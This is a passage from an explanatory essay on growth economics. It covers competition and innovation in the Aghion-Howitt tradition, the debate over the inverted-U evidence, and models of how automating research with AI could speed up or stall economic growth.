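| 0.5 | 6.5% | 10.7% | 45% | 1.54% |
| 0.7 | 8.6% | 9.3% | 35% | 1.58% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 7.6% | 25% | 1.49% |

Growth first rises and then falls as competition gets stronger, a pattern economists call an inverted U. When competition is weak, firms with equal technology have little reason to innovate, so many industries stay level for a long time and would benefit from more competition. When competition is strong, most industries have a leader that does no research and a laggard with little to gain from innovating.

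The model does not always produce an inverted U, and the one in this example is shallow. If laggards copy at 2% a year, growth falls steadily from 1.4% to 1.2% as Δ rises from 0.5 to 1. If they copy at 15%, most industries are level and growth rises steadily from 1.5% to 2.1%. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues prove that growth can rise, fall or follow an inverted U as Δ increases.

### The British evidence

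Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of American patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital. A value of 1 means firms make no profit beyond that cost, and the median was 0.95.

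They then fitted a curve to the 354 yearly observations of industries, allowing for permanent differences between industries and for events that affected every industry in a given year. By their preferred estimates, patenting peaks at an average margin of about 5%. Patenting is about 36% lower at a margin of 10% and about 31% lower at a margin of 1%. These differences are much larger than in the example above, where innovation varies by only about 5%.

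Innovation can also affect competition, for instance when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used policies that changed competition in different industries at different times: the privatizations of the Thatcher government, the European Single Market and orders by the British competition regulator. Politicians had little reason to time these policies according to how much an industry was inventing. The estimated curve hardly changed and peaked at a margin of about 6%.

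Two other predictions held. Firms in more competitive industries were further apart in productivity, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were close together. The first result is more informative, because one might expect competition to drive out the least productive firms and narrow the gap. But the inverted U was not statistically significant when the researchers measured innovation by research spending, for which they had far fewer observations.

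### Later tests

*Innovation and competition* (2012) reanalyses the same data and allows for a change in 1982, when the United States created a specialized appeals court for patents. The inverted U then disappears. Competition is associated with more innovation up to 1982, and there is no relationship from 1983 to 1994. This is a serious problem for the original result, which relies on counts of American patents. A change in American patent law could affect those counts without any change in British innovation.

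Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, used exchange-rate movements to isolate the effect of foreign competition on American manufacturing firms, and found that competition slightly reduced innovation. The step-by-step model allows for this if American industries tend to have wider gaps between leaders and laggards than British ones. But the model can also fit a rise in innovation or an inverted U, so such results support it only if those gaps are measured separately.

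The 2025 Nobel prize brought new scrutiny to the inverted-U finding. *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) suggests that the dots in the original graph look like a curve that flattens out, not one that turns down. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) then refitted the data with a curve that could level off. He still found an inverted U, with a probability of over 99%, but only because his method assumes that every industry has the same curve. He also questioned whether profit margins measure competition well, and why patents should depend on margins in the same year.

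In the theory, the curve should differ between industries because its peak depends on how easily laggards can copy. The British data are therefore weak evidence for an inverted U and provide little evidence of where it peaks. There is stronger evidence that more competition encourages innovation where competition is weak. A review of the wider literature by Britain's competition authority, the CMA (2025), concluded that more competition generally increases innovation, especially in concentrated markets. It added that regulators are rarely concerned with the highly competitive markets where more competition might do harm. The CMA has an interest in this conclusion, but it cites many studies of deregulation that also find gains in productivity.

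### New entrants and distance from the frontier

The two effects are easier to see when firms close to the frontier, the best technology in their industry, are compared with firms far behind it. In a 2009 study that Aghion and colleagues summarize in their survey, researchers followed more than 5,000 British business lines from 1987 to 1993, as technologically advanced foreign firms entered their markets. Productivity then grew faster in the business lines close to the frontier and more slowly in those far from it. This evidence is stronger than the inverted U because it tests whether two groups of firms respond in opposite ways and doesn't depend on a curve bending in the right place.

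A similar argument applies to whole countries. Suppose that each year 5% of a country's industries improve their technology by 30% and another 5% adopt the best technology in the world. Innovation adds 1.5 percentage points to growth. Imitation adds 5 points if the country is half as productive as the world leader, but only 0.6 points if it is 90% as productive. Policies that protect large firms may do little harm while a country is catching up, but much more harm once its growth depends on its own innovations.

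Daron Acemoglu, Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti found this pattern in data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2000, where barriers to starting a firm were associated with slower growth mainly in countries near the frontier. However, the barrier data come from the end of the period, and countries that grew quickly may have removed barriers because they had become rich. Aghion and Howitt also give the example of South Korea, where the large conglomerates, the chaebols, lost influence after the financial crisis of 1997–98. Patenting, productivity growth and the entry of other firms then increased.

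In the basic model, patents encourage research and competition discourages it. In the step-by-step model, the two policies reinforce each other. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to gain the difference between a leader's profit and their own. Patents widen this gap by raising the leader's profit, and competition widens it by lowering the profit of level firms. Consistent with this, Aghion, Howitt and Susanne Prantl found that the European Single Market increased innovation in countries with strong patent protection, but not in those with weaker protection.

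### How incumbents grow

Step-by-step models give incumbents a reason to innovate, but each firm has only one product. Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum's 2004 model explains how firms become large by treating a firm as a collection of products, each of which adds knowledge the firm can use in research. When its research succeeds, the firm takes over a randomly chosen product from another firm. The replacement effect does not arise, because the firm takes a rival's profit instead of replacing its own. It also risks losing each of its products to other firms.

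If each product changes hands at the baseline rate of 5.8% a year and new firms make a quarter of the innovations, then in the long run 54% of firms have only one product. About 10% have five or more, and these firms sell nearly a third of all products. Small firms close more often because a firm with one product closes when it loses that product. Large firms tend to be old because it takes many innovations to become large. Real firms follow all these patterns, which a model with a single product cannot produce.

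In this model, making entry more expensive reduces the number of entrants, but it also frees researchers whom incumbents can then hire. Growth therefore falls by less than entry does, and it may rise.

In Klette and Kortum's model, incumbents grow only at the expense of other firms. Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr added research that improves the products a firm already sells. They found that large incumbents concentrate on such improvements, while small entrants are more likely to produce radically new technologies. If incumbents did all the research, innovations might therefore be frequent but smaller.

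Estimates of how much growth comes from incumbents depend on what counts as entry. The Nobel committee attributes a quarter of growth to entry and exit, which is an average for American plants. Aghion and colleagues also cite estimates of around 50% for manufacturing and 90% for retail. These figures include new plants and shops that existing companies open, so a chain that replaces a local shop counts as an entrant. They are therefore compatible with Garcia-Macia and co-authors' conclusion that incumbents produce most growth.

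### The information technology boom and the slowdown

*A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) also makes large incumbents central to its explanation of recent American growth. The paper starts from productivity growth in manufacturing, trade and services, which averaged 0.79% a year from 1988 to 1995, 2.11% from 1996 to 2005 and 0.37% from 2006 to 2019. Over the same decades, sales became more concentrated in the largest firms.

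Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues model an economy with a few efficient firms and many ordinary ones. Efficient firms, such as Walmart or Amazon, have methods of production and logistics that others find hard to copy and that work for every product they sell. Overhead costs rise faster than the number of product lines a firm runs, which stops the efficient firms from taking over every line. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues suggest that these overhead costs fell, and Aghion and Howitt attribute the change to information technology.

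Any firm can improve a product and take it over, but its markup depends on the firm it displaces, which can still sell the old version. With the estimated step size of 1.246 and an efficiency advantage of 18%, the markups are:

| New leader | Displaced firm is efficient | Displaced firm is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 25% | 47% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 25% |

When overhead costs fall, efficient firms do more research and expand into more products. Growth rises at first because there are more innovations and more of the economy uses the better methods. But as efficient firms expand, the next innovator faces tougher competition. Expected markups fall for both types of firm, so research becomes less attractive and growth drops below its original rate. This is the discouragement effect again, caused here by the success of particular firms.

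In the model, overhead costs have to fall by 19% to match the data, which raises the efficient firms' share of sales from 46% to 58%. The fall in overhead costs accounts for 0.31 points of the 1.31-point rise in growth after 1995 and 0.56 points of the 1.74-point fall after 2005, so most of the boom and most of the slowdown have other causes. It also accounts for 0.25 of the 0.42 points by which growth ended up below its rate before the boom. To match the rest of this long-run decline, research has to become 11% more expensive, which fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

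Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues also consider whether efficient firms increased their advantage by 4%. This would reduce long-run growth by 0.63 percentage points, more than it actually fell, so research would have to have become 11% cheaper to match the observed decline. That conflicts with the evidence on research productivity, so falling overhead costs are the more plausible cause.

The effect on welfare is less clear. In the 2022 version, the fall in overhead costs is as harmful as a permanent 0.12% cut in consumption, because slower long-run growth outweighs the boom. In an earlier draft, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2020) found a modest gain. Workers' share of income also barely changes in the model, but it actually fell by about 6 percentage points in these industries between 1987 and 2012. In the final article, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2023) claim only that the model matches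 the trends qualitatively.

Akcigit and Sina Ates instead attribute the slowdown to laggards now finding it harder to catch up, partly because leaders acquire patents defensively. In the step-by-step example with Δ = 0.7, cutting the copying rate from 5% to 2% a year reduces growth from 1.58% to 1.38%. Leaders then keep their position for 14 years on average instead of 11. Slower catch-up explains why profits rose while growth fell, but not why growth first sped up.

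Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi instead blame falling interest rates. Lower rates encourage research in the basic model, but in their model lower rates make a long lead more valuable, so leaders pull further ahead and laggards give up. These explanations could all be partly right. Klenow and Huiyu Li found that innovation by large incumbents, rather than the entry and exit of firms, caused most of both the boom and the slowdown. Their finding best fits the overhead-cost explanation.

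## Automating the work of research

In the models so far, people do all the research. In reality, machines already do part of it, and AI could do much more. How much this would speed up innovation depends on how much the remaining human work slows down the rest.

### Research as a bundle of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe research as a set of tasks, such as ordering supplies, sequencing genomes and analysing data. In their model, people do each task until a machine can, and then capital, which includes the computers that run AI, does it.

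Let β be the share of research tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital in research and n the number of researchers. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital, and each remaining task gets n/(1 − β) people. Together they produce an amount of effective research

E = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(n/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

which replaces n in the semi-endogenous growth equation:

g = λE·ln γ/A^b

As before, b measures how quickly research gets harder as productivity A rises. With β = 0, E is simply n.

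The exponent ρ determines how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, ε = 1/(1 − ρ). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, researchers use about ε% more of it relative to the other.

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks. People design experiments and machines analyse the results. Effective research starts at 1. The machines then do far more analysis, while people do the same amount of design work.

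| Elasticity, ε | 10 times the analysis | 100 times the analysis | Unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between analysis and design is 0.5, even unlimited analysis only doubles effective research, because people still have to design the experiments. Design is then a bottleneck task, meaning one that is essential, hard to replace and not yet automated. If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough analysis can make up for any shortage of design.

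Aghion and colleagues focus on elasticities below 1, following William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly.

### A single wave of automation

Suppose β rises once, from 0 to 0.5, and machines are so abundant that they never run short. At an elasticity ε of 0.5, effective research becomes four times as large. Unlimited machine work doubles it, as in the table, and it doubles again because the people who did the automated half can move to the other half. In general, the multiple is (1 − β)^(−1/(1−ε)), which is only 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3.

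With b = 3, growth jumps and eventually falls back, as it does after a one-time improvement in research tools. Here it jumps to four times its old rate, and productivity ends up 59% higher than it would have been. Growth stays four times as fast only if b = 0, as in the 1992 model.

The result is different when the elasticity is exactly 1, because capital accumulates and automation makes it permanently more important in research. If people alone make the goods and the population grows at rate p, long-run growth is p/(b − β), as long as β is below b. With b = 1 and p = 1%, automating half of research would raise long-run growth from 1% to 2%. With b = 3, it would raise growth only from 0.33% to 0.40%.

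When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, people are no longer essential. Accumulating machines can then be enough for research to take off, even if β never rises again. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat elasticities below 1 as the natural case.

### Steady automation without more researchers

Aghion and colleagues also consider a process in which machines take over a constant fraction, a, of the remaining human tasks each year. People never run out of tasks, but the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. Long-run growth is

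g = (a/(1 − ε) + growth rate of n)/b

If the elasticity is 0.5 and b = 3, growth of 1.5% a year with a constant number of researchers requires a to be 2.25%, which means the human share of research tasks halves about every 31 years. Without automation, the number of researchers would have to grow by 4.5% a year to produce the same growth.

The formula holds only if the supply of machines grows fast enough, by more than 4.5% a year in this example. In the model, people alone make the goods, and the stock of machines grows only as fast as output, at 1.5% a year. Machines would then be scarce instead of people, and growth would slow. The problem disappears if b is below 1, or if the machines themselves improve quickly. Aghion and colleagues compare Colossus, a British code-breaking computer of 1943, with the fastest machine of 2016, which did about 10¹¹ times as many operations per second. That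 is an improvement of more than 40% a year, so computing has easily met the requirement, though laboratory equipment may not have.

### Full automation and infinite output

When machines do every research task, effective research is simply K. If capital grows in proportion to productivity, the growth rate is proportional to A/A^b. Write c for 1 − b and k for a constant. Then

dA/dt = k·A^(1+c)

If c is zero, growth is constant, and if c is negative, growth fades. If c is positive, each improvement speeds up the next by more than it adds to the difficulty. To solve the equation, move the terms in A to one side and integrate from time 0, when productivity is A₀:

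A₀^(−c) − A^(−c) = c·k·t

A = [A₀^(−c) − c·k·t]^(−1/c)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite date, when A becomes infinite. Because the growth rate at the start is g₀ = k·A₀^c, that date is

t* = 1/(c·g₀)

Suppose full automation raises growth to 10% a year and b is 0.5, so c is also 0.5. The date is 20 years away. After 10 years, growth has doubled to 20% a year and productivity is four times its starting level. After 18 years, growth is 100% a year and productivity is 100 times its starting level. If growth started at 1.5% instead, the date would be 133 years away.

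In the full model, capital does not keep up with productivity, A. Aghion and colleagues show that output still becomes infinite in finite time, because the growth rate of A is eventually at least A raised to a positive power. They call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Since infinite output is impossible, the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

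A Type I explosion can happen when machines make all the goods, including more machines, while research goes on as before. Output is then A·K. If people save 20% of output, 5% of the machines wear out each year and A grows at 1.5%, the growth rate is 1.5% + 0.2A − 5%. With A = 0.35, this is 3.5%. A doubles every 46 years, so growth reaches 10.5% after 46 years and 24.5% after 92. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of such models, also concludes that automating production alone would speed up growth dramatically.

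The research explosion requires b to be below 1, and American data suggest a value of about 3. At that value, automating all research but no production would make growth jump and then fade. Aghion and colleagues call this a search limit. Research may be getting harder partly because people need longer and longer to learn what others have already found, and AI may remove that cause. But if research is also getting harder because the easy discoveries have already been made, AI cannot remove that cause.

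Physical limits could also stop an explosion. Carnot's theorem caps the share of heat that a power plant can turn into electricity, so no design could triple the efficiency of a plant that already converts half its heat. Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. If physical work is essential, the direct effect on output could be modest, unless the AI also finds much faster ways to improve physical work.

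### Explosion with partial automation

At an elasticity of 1, an explosion does not require full automation. Let κ be the share of production tasks that machines do. Capital then grows in the long run roughly like A^(1/(1−κ)), because higher productivity leads to more investment, which raises output again. Putting this into the growth equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(β/(1−κ) − b), which rises with A if

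β > b(1 − κ)

If machines do 40% of production tasks, they would have to do more than 30% of research tasks when b = 0.5, and more than 60% when b = 1. When b = 3, they would have to do more than 180%, which is impossible. Even if research were fully automated, machines would have to do more than two thirds of production tasks when b = 3.

This argument shows only that growth cannot remain constant. The condition for output to become infinite in finite time is right, but the proof contains an error. Its last line adds up the exponents of A incorrectly. If machines do half the tasks in both production and research and b is 0.5, the exponents add up to −0.5, but the printed formula gives +1. In his annotated copy of the published chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Charles Jones marks this step as wrong, credits Philip Trammell with finding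 the mistake, and refers to Trammell's correct proof. Another note links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

The assumption about the elasticity matters more than the error. If the elasticity is below 1, growth cannot explode while a fixed share of essential tasks, however small, can be done only by people.

### The case that bottlenecks hold growth back

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only once machines do the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a related argument about automated research.

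In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the history of automation to estimate how long this could take. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes exactly as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If a machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than a worker's, it doubles relative to the worker's in about 20 years. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

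Jones and Tonetti choose an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital can replace labour in the whole economy average about 0.3, and some recent ones are between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because part of the measured substitution comes from firms automating more tasks. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although the amount of computing has grown enormously. This is good evidence that computing is a poor substitute for other inputs in the economy as a whole, but weaker evidence about tasks within research, for which Jones and Tonetti have no separate estimate.

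At that elasticity, an unlimited supply of every task now done by software would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of output, would raise it by 18%. These figures assume that the amount of work on other tasks stays the same. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, the gain would be about 48%. The actual gain would fall somewhere in between, since many displaced workers would be less good at the remaining tasks.

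Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with b = 3, and with people becoming 0.5% more productive each year. They use a single measure of feedback:

Φ = (1/b)·[0.5 + θ·s/(1 − s)]

Here, s is capital's share of income, and θ is the percentage by which machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, unless some tasks always need people. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population.

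In one simulation, machines improve relative to people by 3.6 points a year, as they have across American business. This makes θ about 4.1 and Φ 0.95. With the population growing at 1% a year, long-run growth would be 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate very slowly. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. The long-run rate is also sensitive to Φ, and would be 9% if Φ were 0.90.

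The other simulation uses the computer industry's difference of 9.5 points a year, which makes θ about 10 and Φ about 2.1. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve.

By May 2026, Jones had raised the figures for the faster simulation, with growth reaching 13% in slides for a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, dates the 13% to 2040 but expects at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts Jones's slower outlook but points out that discussions of AI give much less attention to possible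 gains in health.

### The case that fast automation overcomes them

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get much faster growth by dividing research into sectors that help one another. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

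Suppose AI does all software research, and effective research effort is the quality of the AI software multiplied by the speed of the chips it runs on. If b is 1.2 for software, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by 1% but makes the next improvement 1.2% harder, so software progress would fade without faster chips.

Suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, with an elasticity of 1. Research productivity for chips has halved about once for every five doublings under Moore's Law, so b is about 0.2 for chips. In this example, growth explodes if 1/b for software plus 0.05/b for chips is greater than 1. The sum is 0.83 + 0.25 = 1.08, so automating 5% of chip research is enough. If b were 1.4 for software, the sum would be 0.96 and growth would fade.

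Davidson and colleagues simulate fully automated software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors. Based on recent trends in AI progress, the simulation produces a Type II explosion within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the conclusion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

| | Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | Davidson and colleagues |
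|---|---|---|---|
| What machines do at the start | about 81% of all tasks | about 81% of all tasks | all software research, 5% of research elsewhere |
| Basis for the speed of progress | American business since 1950 | American computer industry, 1987–2017 | recent AI progress |
| Result | 2.5% growth by 2075 | infinite income around 2060, if machines can do every task | infinite income within six years |

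The two sides disagree more about speed than about theory. In both models, feedback can overcome rising difficulty, but bottleneck tasks delay this. The formula for steady automation shows how much the speed matters. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 and b = 3, and assumes a constant number of researchers and abundant machines.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for human tasks to halve | Growth of effective research | Productivity growth |
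|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 17 years | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 71% | 24% |

Jones and Tonetti's simulations start with automation rates of 1.7% and 4%. The lower rate is the American average since 1950, based on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks that machines did in each period. Even if those estimates are right, they cover decades when machines could do little skilled mental work, so they are a poor guide to how fast more capable machines will automate tasks.

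The six-year result has a different weakness, which is that the tasks people still do after several rounds of automation are likely to be the hardest to automate. Some of them, such as building a chip factory or running a clinical trial, take time however well they are planned. A rate of 20% or 50% might therefore hold for a few years in software but not for long enough in the rest of the economy. Slow growth in the early years would not settle whether the result is right, because at an elasticity of 0.3 each halving of the human share multiplies effective research by the same 2.7, so the last few halvings bring most of the total gain.

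### Who pays for the research

None of these models includes a firm that does research to win a monopoly and then loses it to the next innovator. Aghion and colleagues take the number of researchers and the saving rate as given. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy always spends the same share of output on research, and in Davidson and colleagues' model higher output pays for more research. So in these models an explosion never reduces anyone's reason to invest in research.

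In the Aghion-Howitt model, faster growth could weaken the incentive to do research because each innovation would be replaced sooner. If each innovation multiplies productivity by 1.3, growth of 10% a year requires an innovation every 2.6 years on average, and growth of 30% requires one about every ten months. At an interest rate of 7%, a patent would be worth 2.2 years of its initial profit with 10% growth and ten months of it with 30% growth, compared with almost eight years in the baseline economy. Machine research could still be profitable if its cost fell as fast as the value of a patent. Research that also needs expensive human work might not be, and the appendix to Aghion and colleagues' chapter examines a case in which this stops growth.

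## Whether faster obsolescence could stop research

In the basic Aghion-Howitt model, a permanent rise in research productivity shortens monopolies but still draws more people into research. Changes endanger research when they shorten monopolies without improving researchers' chances of success by as much. In one model of this, from *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI speeds up innovation across the whole economy and so lowers the expected reward for risky projects. Economists have also asked whether the reward could fall so far that research stops.

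### When research is productive only some of the time

In an appendix to their 1992 article, Aghion and Howitt gave an example in which research productivity switches between two levels, and raising one of them can cut average research towards zero.

Suppose λ in the baseline economy is 0.2 in normal periods and higher in booms. Each innovation starts a new period, which is equally likely to be normal or a boom. A firm that innovates in a normal period therefore has an even chance of starting its monopoly in a boom. During a boom, research pays so well that most skilled workers do it. A monopoly that starts in a boom soon ends, and while it lasts, its owner has few workers left to make the product.

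When λ is 0.4 in booms, a patent that begins in a boom is worth only about an eighth as much as one that begins in a normal period. Researchers in normal periods face the risk that their patents will begin in a boom, but they get no benefit from the higher λ.

| λ in booms | Research labour, normal periods | Research labour, booms | Average research labour | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
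| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.0% |
| no limit | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.7% |

If λ were 0.4 all the time, growth would be 4.0%. Raising it to 0.4 only in booms lowers growth from 1.5% to 1.0%, because research in normal periods falls by almost two thirds. Normal periods then last about 50 years on average and booms about three, so the economy spends nearly all its time growing slowly.

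More frequent booms make the problem worse. If λ in booms is extremely high and more than 61% of innovations start a boom, nobody does research in a normal period. The economy then never leaves that period, so average research is zero.

This trap depends on the assumption that only an innovation can start a boom. If booms began on fixed dates regardless of what people did, research would slump before each boom and then recover. A firm that expects AI to make research much more productive within a few years is closer to this second case. It has a reason to do less research now, because anything it invents may soon be obsolete, but that reason disappears once the better tools arrive.

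### A new technology and the product built on it

In the appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion and colleagues argue that a very capable AI could end growth, because innovations would become obsolete so quickly that people would stop doing research.

Every innovation in their model takes two stages. A new general-purpose technology appears, and only then can researchers invent a product that uses it, which they do at the usual rate, λn. The next technology comes as a by-product of people's experience using the current one, and new technologies arrive at a rate of μ a year.

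The economy therefore alternates between two phases. In the research phase, n workers try to develop a product from the new technology while the rest make the old product. In the manufacturing phase, the new product is on sale and all skilled workers make it, because there is nothing to research until the next technology arrives.

A patent lasts through one manufacturing phase and the research phase that follows it. Let π₂ and V₂ be the yearly profit and the value of the patent in the manufacturing phase, and π₁ and V₁ the same quantities in the research phase, all measured relative to current productivity. Then

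rV₂ = π₂ + μ(V₁ − V₂)

rV₁ = π₁ − λnV₁

The arrival of a new technology changes the patent's value from V₂ to V₁, and the invention of the next product makes the patent worthless. A researcher who succeeds wins a patent at the start of a manufacturing phase, so the research arbitrage condition is w₁ = λγV₂, where w₁ is the wage in the research phase. Substituting for V₂ gives

w₁ = λγ[π₂ + μπ₁/(r + λn)]/(r + μ)

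The average time between innovations is the wait for a technology plus the wait for its product, so

g = ln γ/(1/μ + 1/(λn))

Aghion and colleagues model powerful AI as μ rising without limit. They write that n "obviously" falls to zero, so the research phase never ends and growth stops. In their introduction and conclusion, they say more cautiously that AI could slow or even end growth.

### Why research does not stop in this model

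Their own equations contradict the claim. As μ rises, the term π₂/(r + μ) disappears and μ/(r + μ) approaches 1, which leaves

w₁ = λγπ₁/(r + λn)

This is the research arbitrage condition of the basic model, and its solution in the baseline economy is 29% of skilled labour in research, not zero. The last equation in the appendix also has a wage where the profit π₂ should be, but the error does not matter because that term disappears too.

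| Arrival rate of technologies, μ | Average wait for a technology | Research labour in the research phase | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.66 | 0.95% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.53 | 1.35% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.34 | 1.58% |
| no limit | none | 0.29 | 1.51% |

Research labour falls as technologies arrive faster. When μ is low, a new product has a long manufacturing phase in which no one can replace it, and this makes research attractive. That safe period disappears when μ is high. But even after a new technology arrives, people have to invent a better product before the old one is replaced, so the slowness of human research protects the incumbent.

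If almost nobody did research, the next patent would last almost forever. In the baseline economy, research would then pay 2.6 times the manufacturing wage, and workers would move into it. With no research at all, a patent would be worth π/r for any μ, so whether anybody does research does not depend on μ.

Faster technology can slow growth, as Aghion and colleagues argue, but the effect in this example is small. Growth peaks at about 1.6%, when a technology takes about three years to arrive. Raising μ further, even without limit, lowers growth by less than 0.1 percentage points.

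Economists who checked the chapter seem to have missed the error. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues leaves the appendix's conclusion unchanged. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, counted ten errors, half of them already corrected in Jones's copy, and judged that none overturned the central conclusions. He described the appendix without questioning its proof.

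### If the new technology ends the old profit

The claim would hold under a different assumption. Suppose that when a new general-purpose technology arrives, its owner immediately takes over the old product's market at the same price. The patent is then worth only

V₂ = π₂/(r + μ)

which falls to zero as μ rises. Slow human research no longer protects the incumbent, because the profit ends before anyone has invented the next product.

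In the baseline economy, growth in this version peaks at almost 1.0% when a technology arrives about every 15 years. Growth drops quickly if technologies arrive more often, and research stops when μ is above 0.109, or about one technology every nine years. If rivals instead sold the old product at cost as soon as the technology arrived, they would hire more workers and push up the manufacturing wage. Research would then stop at a μ of only 0.036, or one technology every 28 years.

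The startup Reforged Labs may be an example of a new technology directly eroding a profit. PocketGamer.biz's *Reforged Labs shuts down* reports that the company, which sold AI-made video advertisements to game studios, is closing after three years. It raised $3.9 million in 2024. Its co-founder Robert Huynh said rapid advances in AI had reduced the value of what it offered. But he also said the market was too small, and the company had tried and failed to expand beyond games, so AI may not have been the main cause.

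Aghion and colleagues add, however, that growth could become explosive again if machines could also do the second stage, inventing the product. In the version where the new technology takes the old profit, this would help only if machine research became cheaper about as fast as patents lost value.

They also note that they treat the rise in μ as free. If raising μ cost money, people would have less reason to pay for it as human research dwindled, since new technologies would lead to few new products. μ would therefore stop rising before growth ended. They concede in a footnote that AI might become so cheap that this protection fails. The protection is also weaker if the owner of a new technology takes over existing profits, because the owner then gains even if nobody builds a new product on the technology.

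### Faster copying

If close copies of a product arrive at a rate of h a year and take the whole profit, the value of a patent falls to

V = π/(r + λn + h)

and the solution for research labour becomes

n = (γmN − (r + h)/λ)/(1 + γm)

Copying therefore has the same effect on research as a higher interest rate. Copying at 5% a year cuts research in the baseline economy from 29% of skilled labour to 16%, and growth from 1.5% to 0.8%. Output is about 9% higher at first because more people manufacture, but slower growth cancels that gain in about 12 years. Research stops when h is above 0.109. This is the same threshold as before because in both cases the profit ends at a fixed rate that does not depend on human research.

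These figures apply when a copier charges the same price as the innovator. If copiers cut the price to cost, manufacturing wages would rise and people would do even less research.

Copying has a different effect in the step-by-step model, where a firm that copies its rival's technology draws level and may then try to overtake. The table compares the two models. The step-by-step figures use the earlier example with the strength of competition, Δ, at 0.7.

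| Copying rate, h | Growth in the basic model | Growth in the step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.51% | 1.21% |
| 5% | 0.82% | 1.58% |
| 10% | 0.13% | 1.77% |
| 15% | 0 | 1.80% |
| 30% | 0 | 1.54% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.67% |

Aghion and colleagues make a similar point informally. They suggest that AI could make reverse engineering easier, which might stimulate innovation in industries with little imitation because firms would try to escape their competitors. But too much imitation, or imitation that comes too soon, would discourage innovation.

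In the step-by-step example, growth rises because copying makes more industries level, and both firms compete for the lead only in level industries. Each level firm does less research, because copying shortens any lead it wins. At a copying rate of 15%, a level firm innovates at 5.6% a year, about half its rate without copying, but 61% of industries are level instead of 21%.

The step-by-step result depends on copiers being able to do good research once they have caught up. If they only sell cheap copies, the basic model is a better guide.

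AI may also raise research productivity while it makes copying easier. In the basic model, research survives as long as

λγmN > r + h

If λ doubles to 0.4 in the baseline economy, growth stays at or above 1.5% as long as the copying rate is at most about 18% a year. Research stops at a copying rate of about 29%, when an innovator can expect to be copied within three and a half years. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it speeds up research or copying more, which probably differs between industries.

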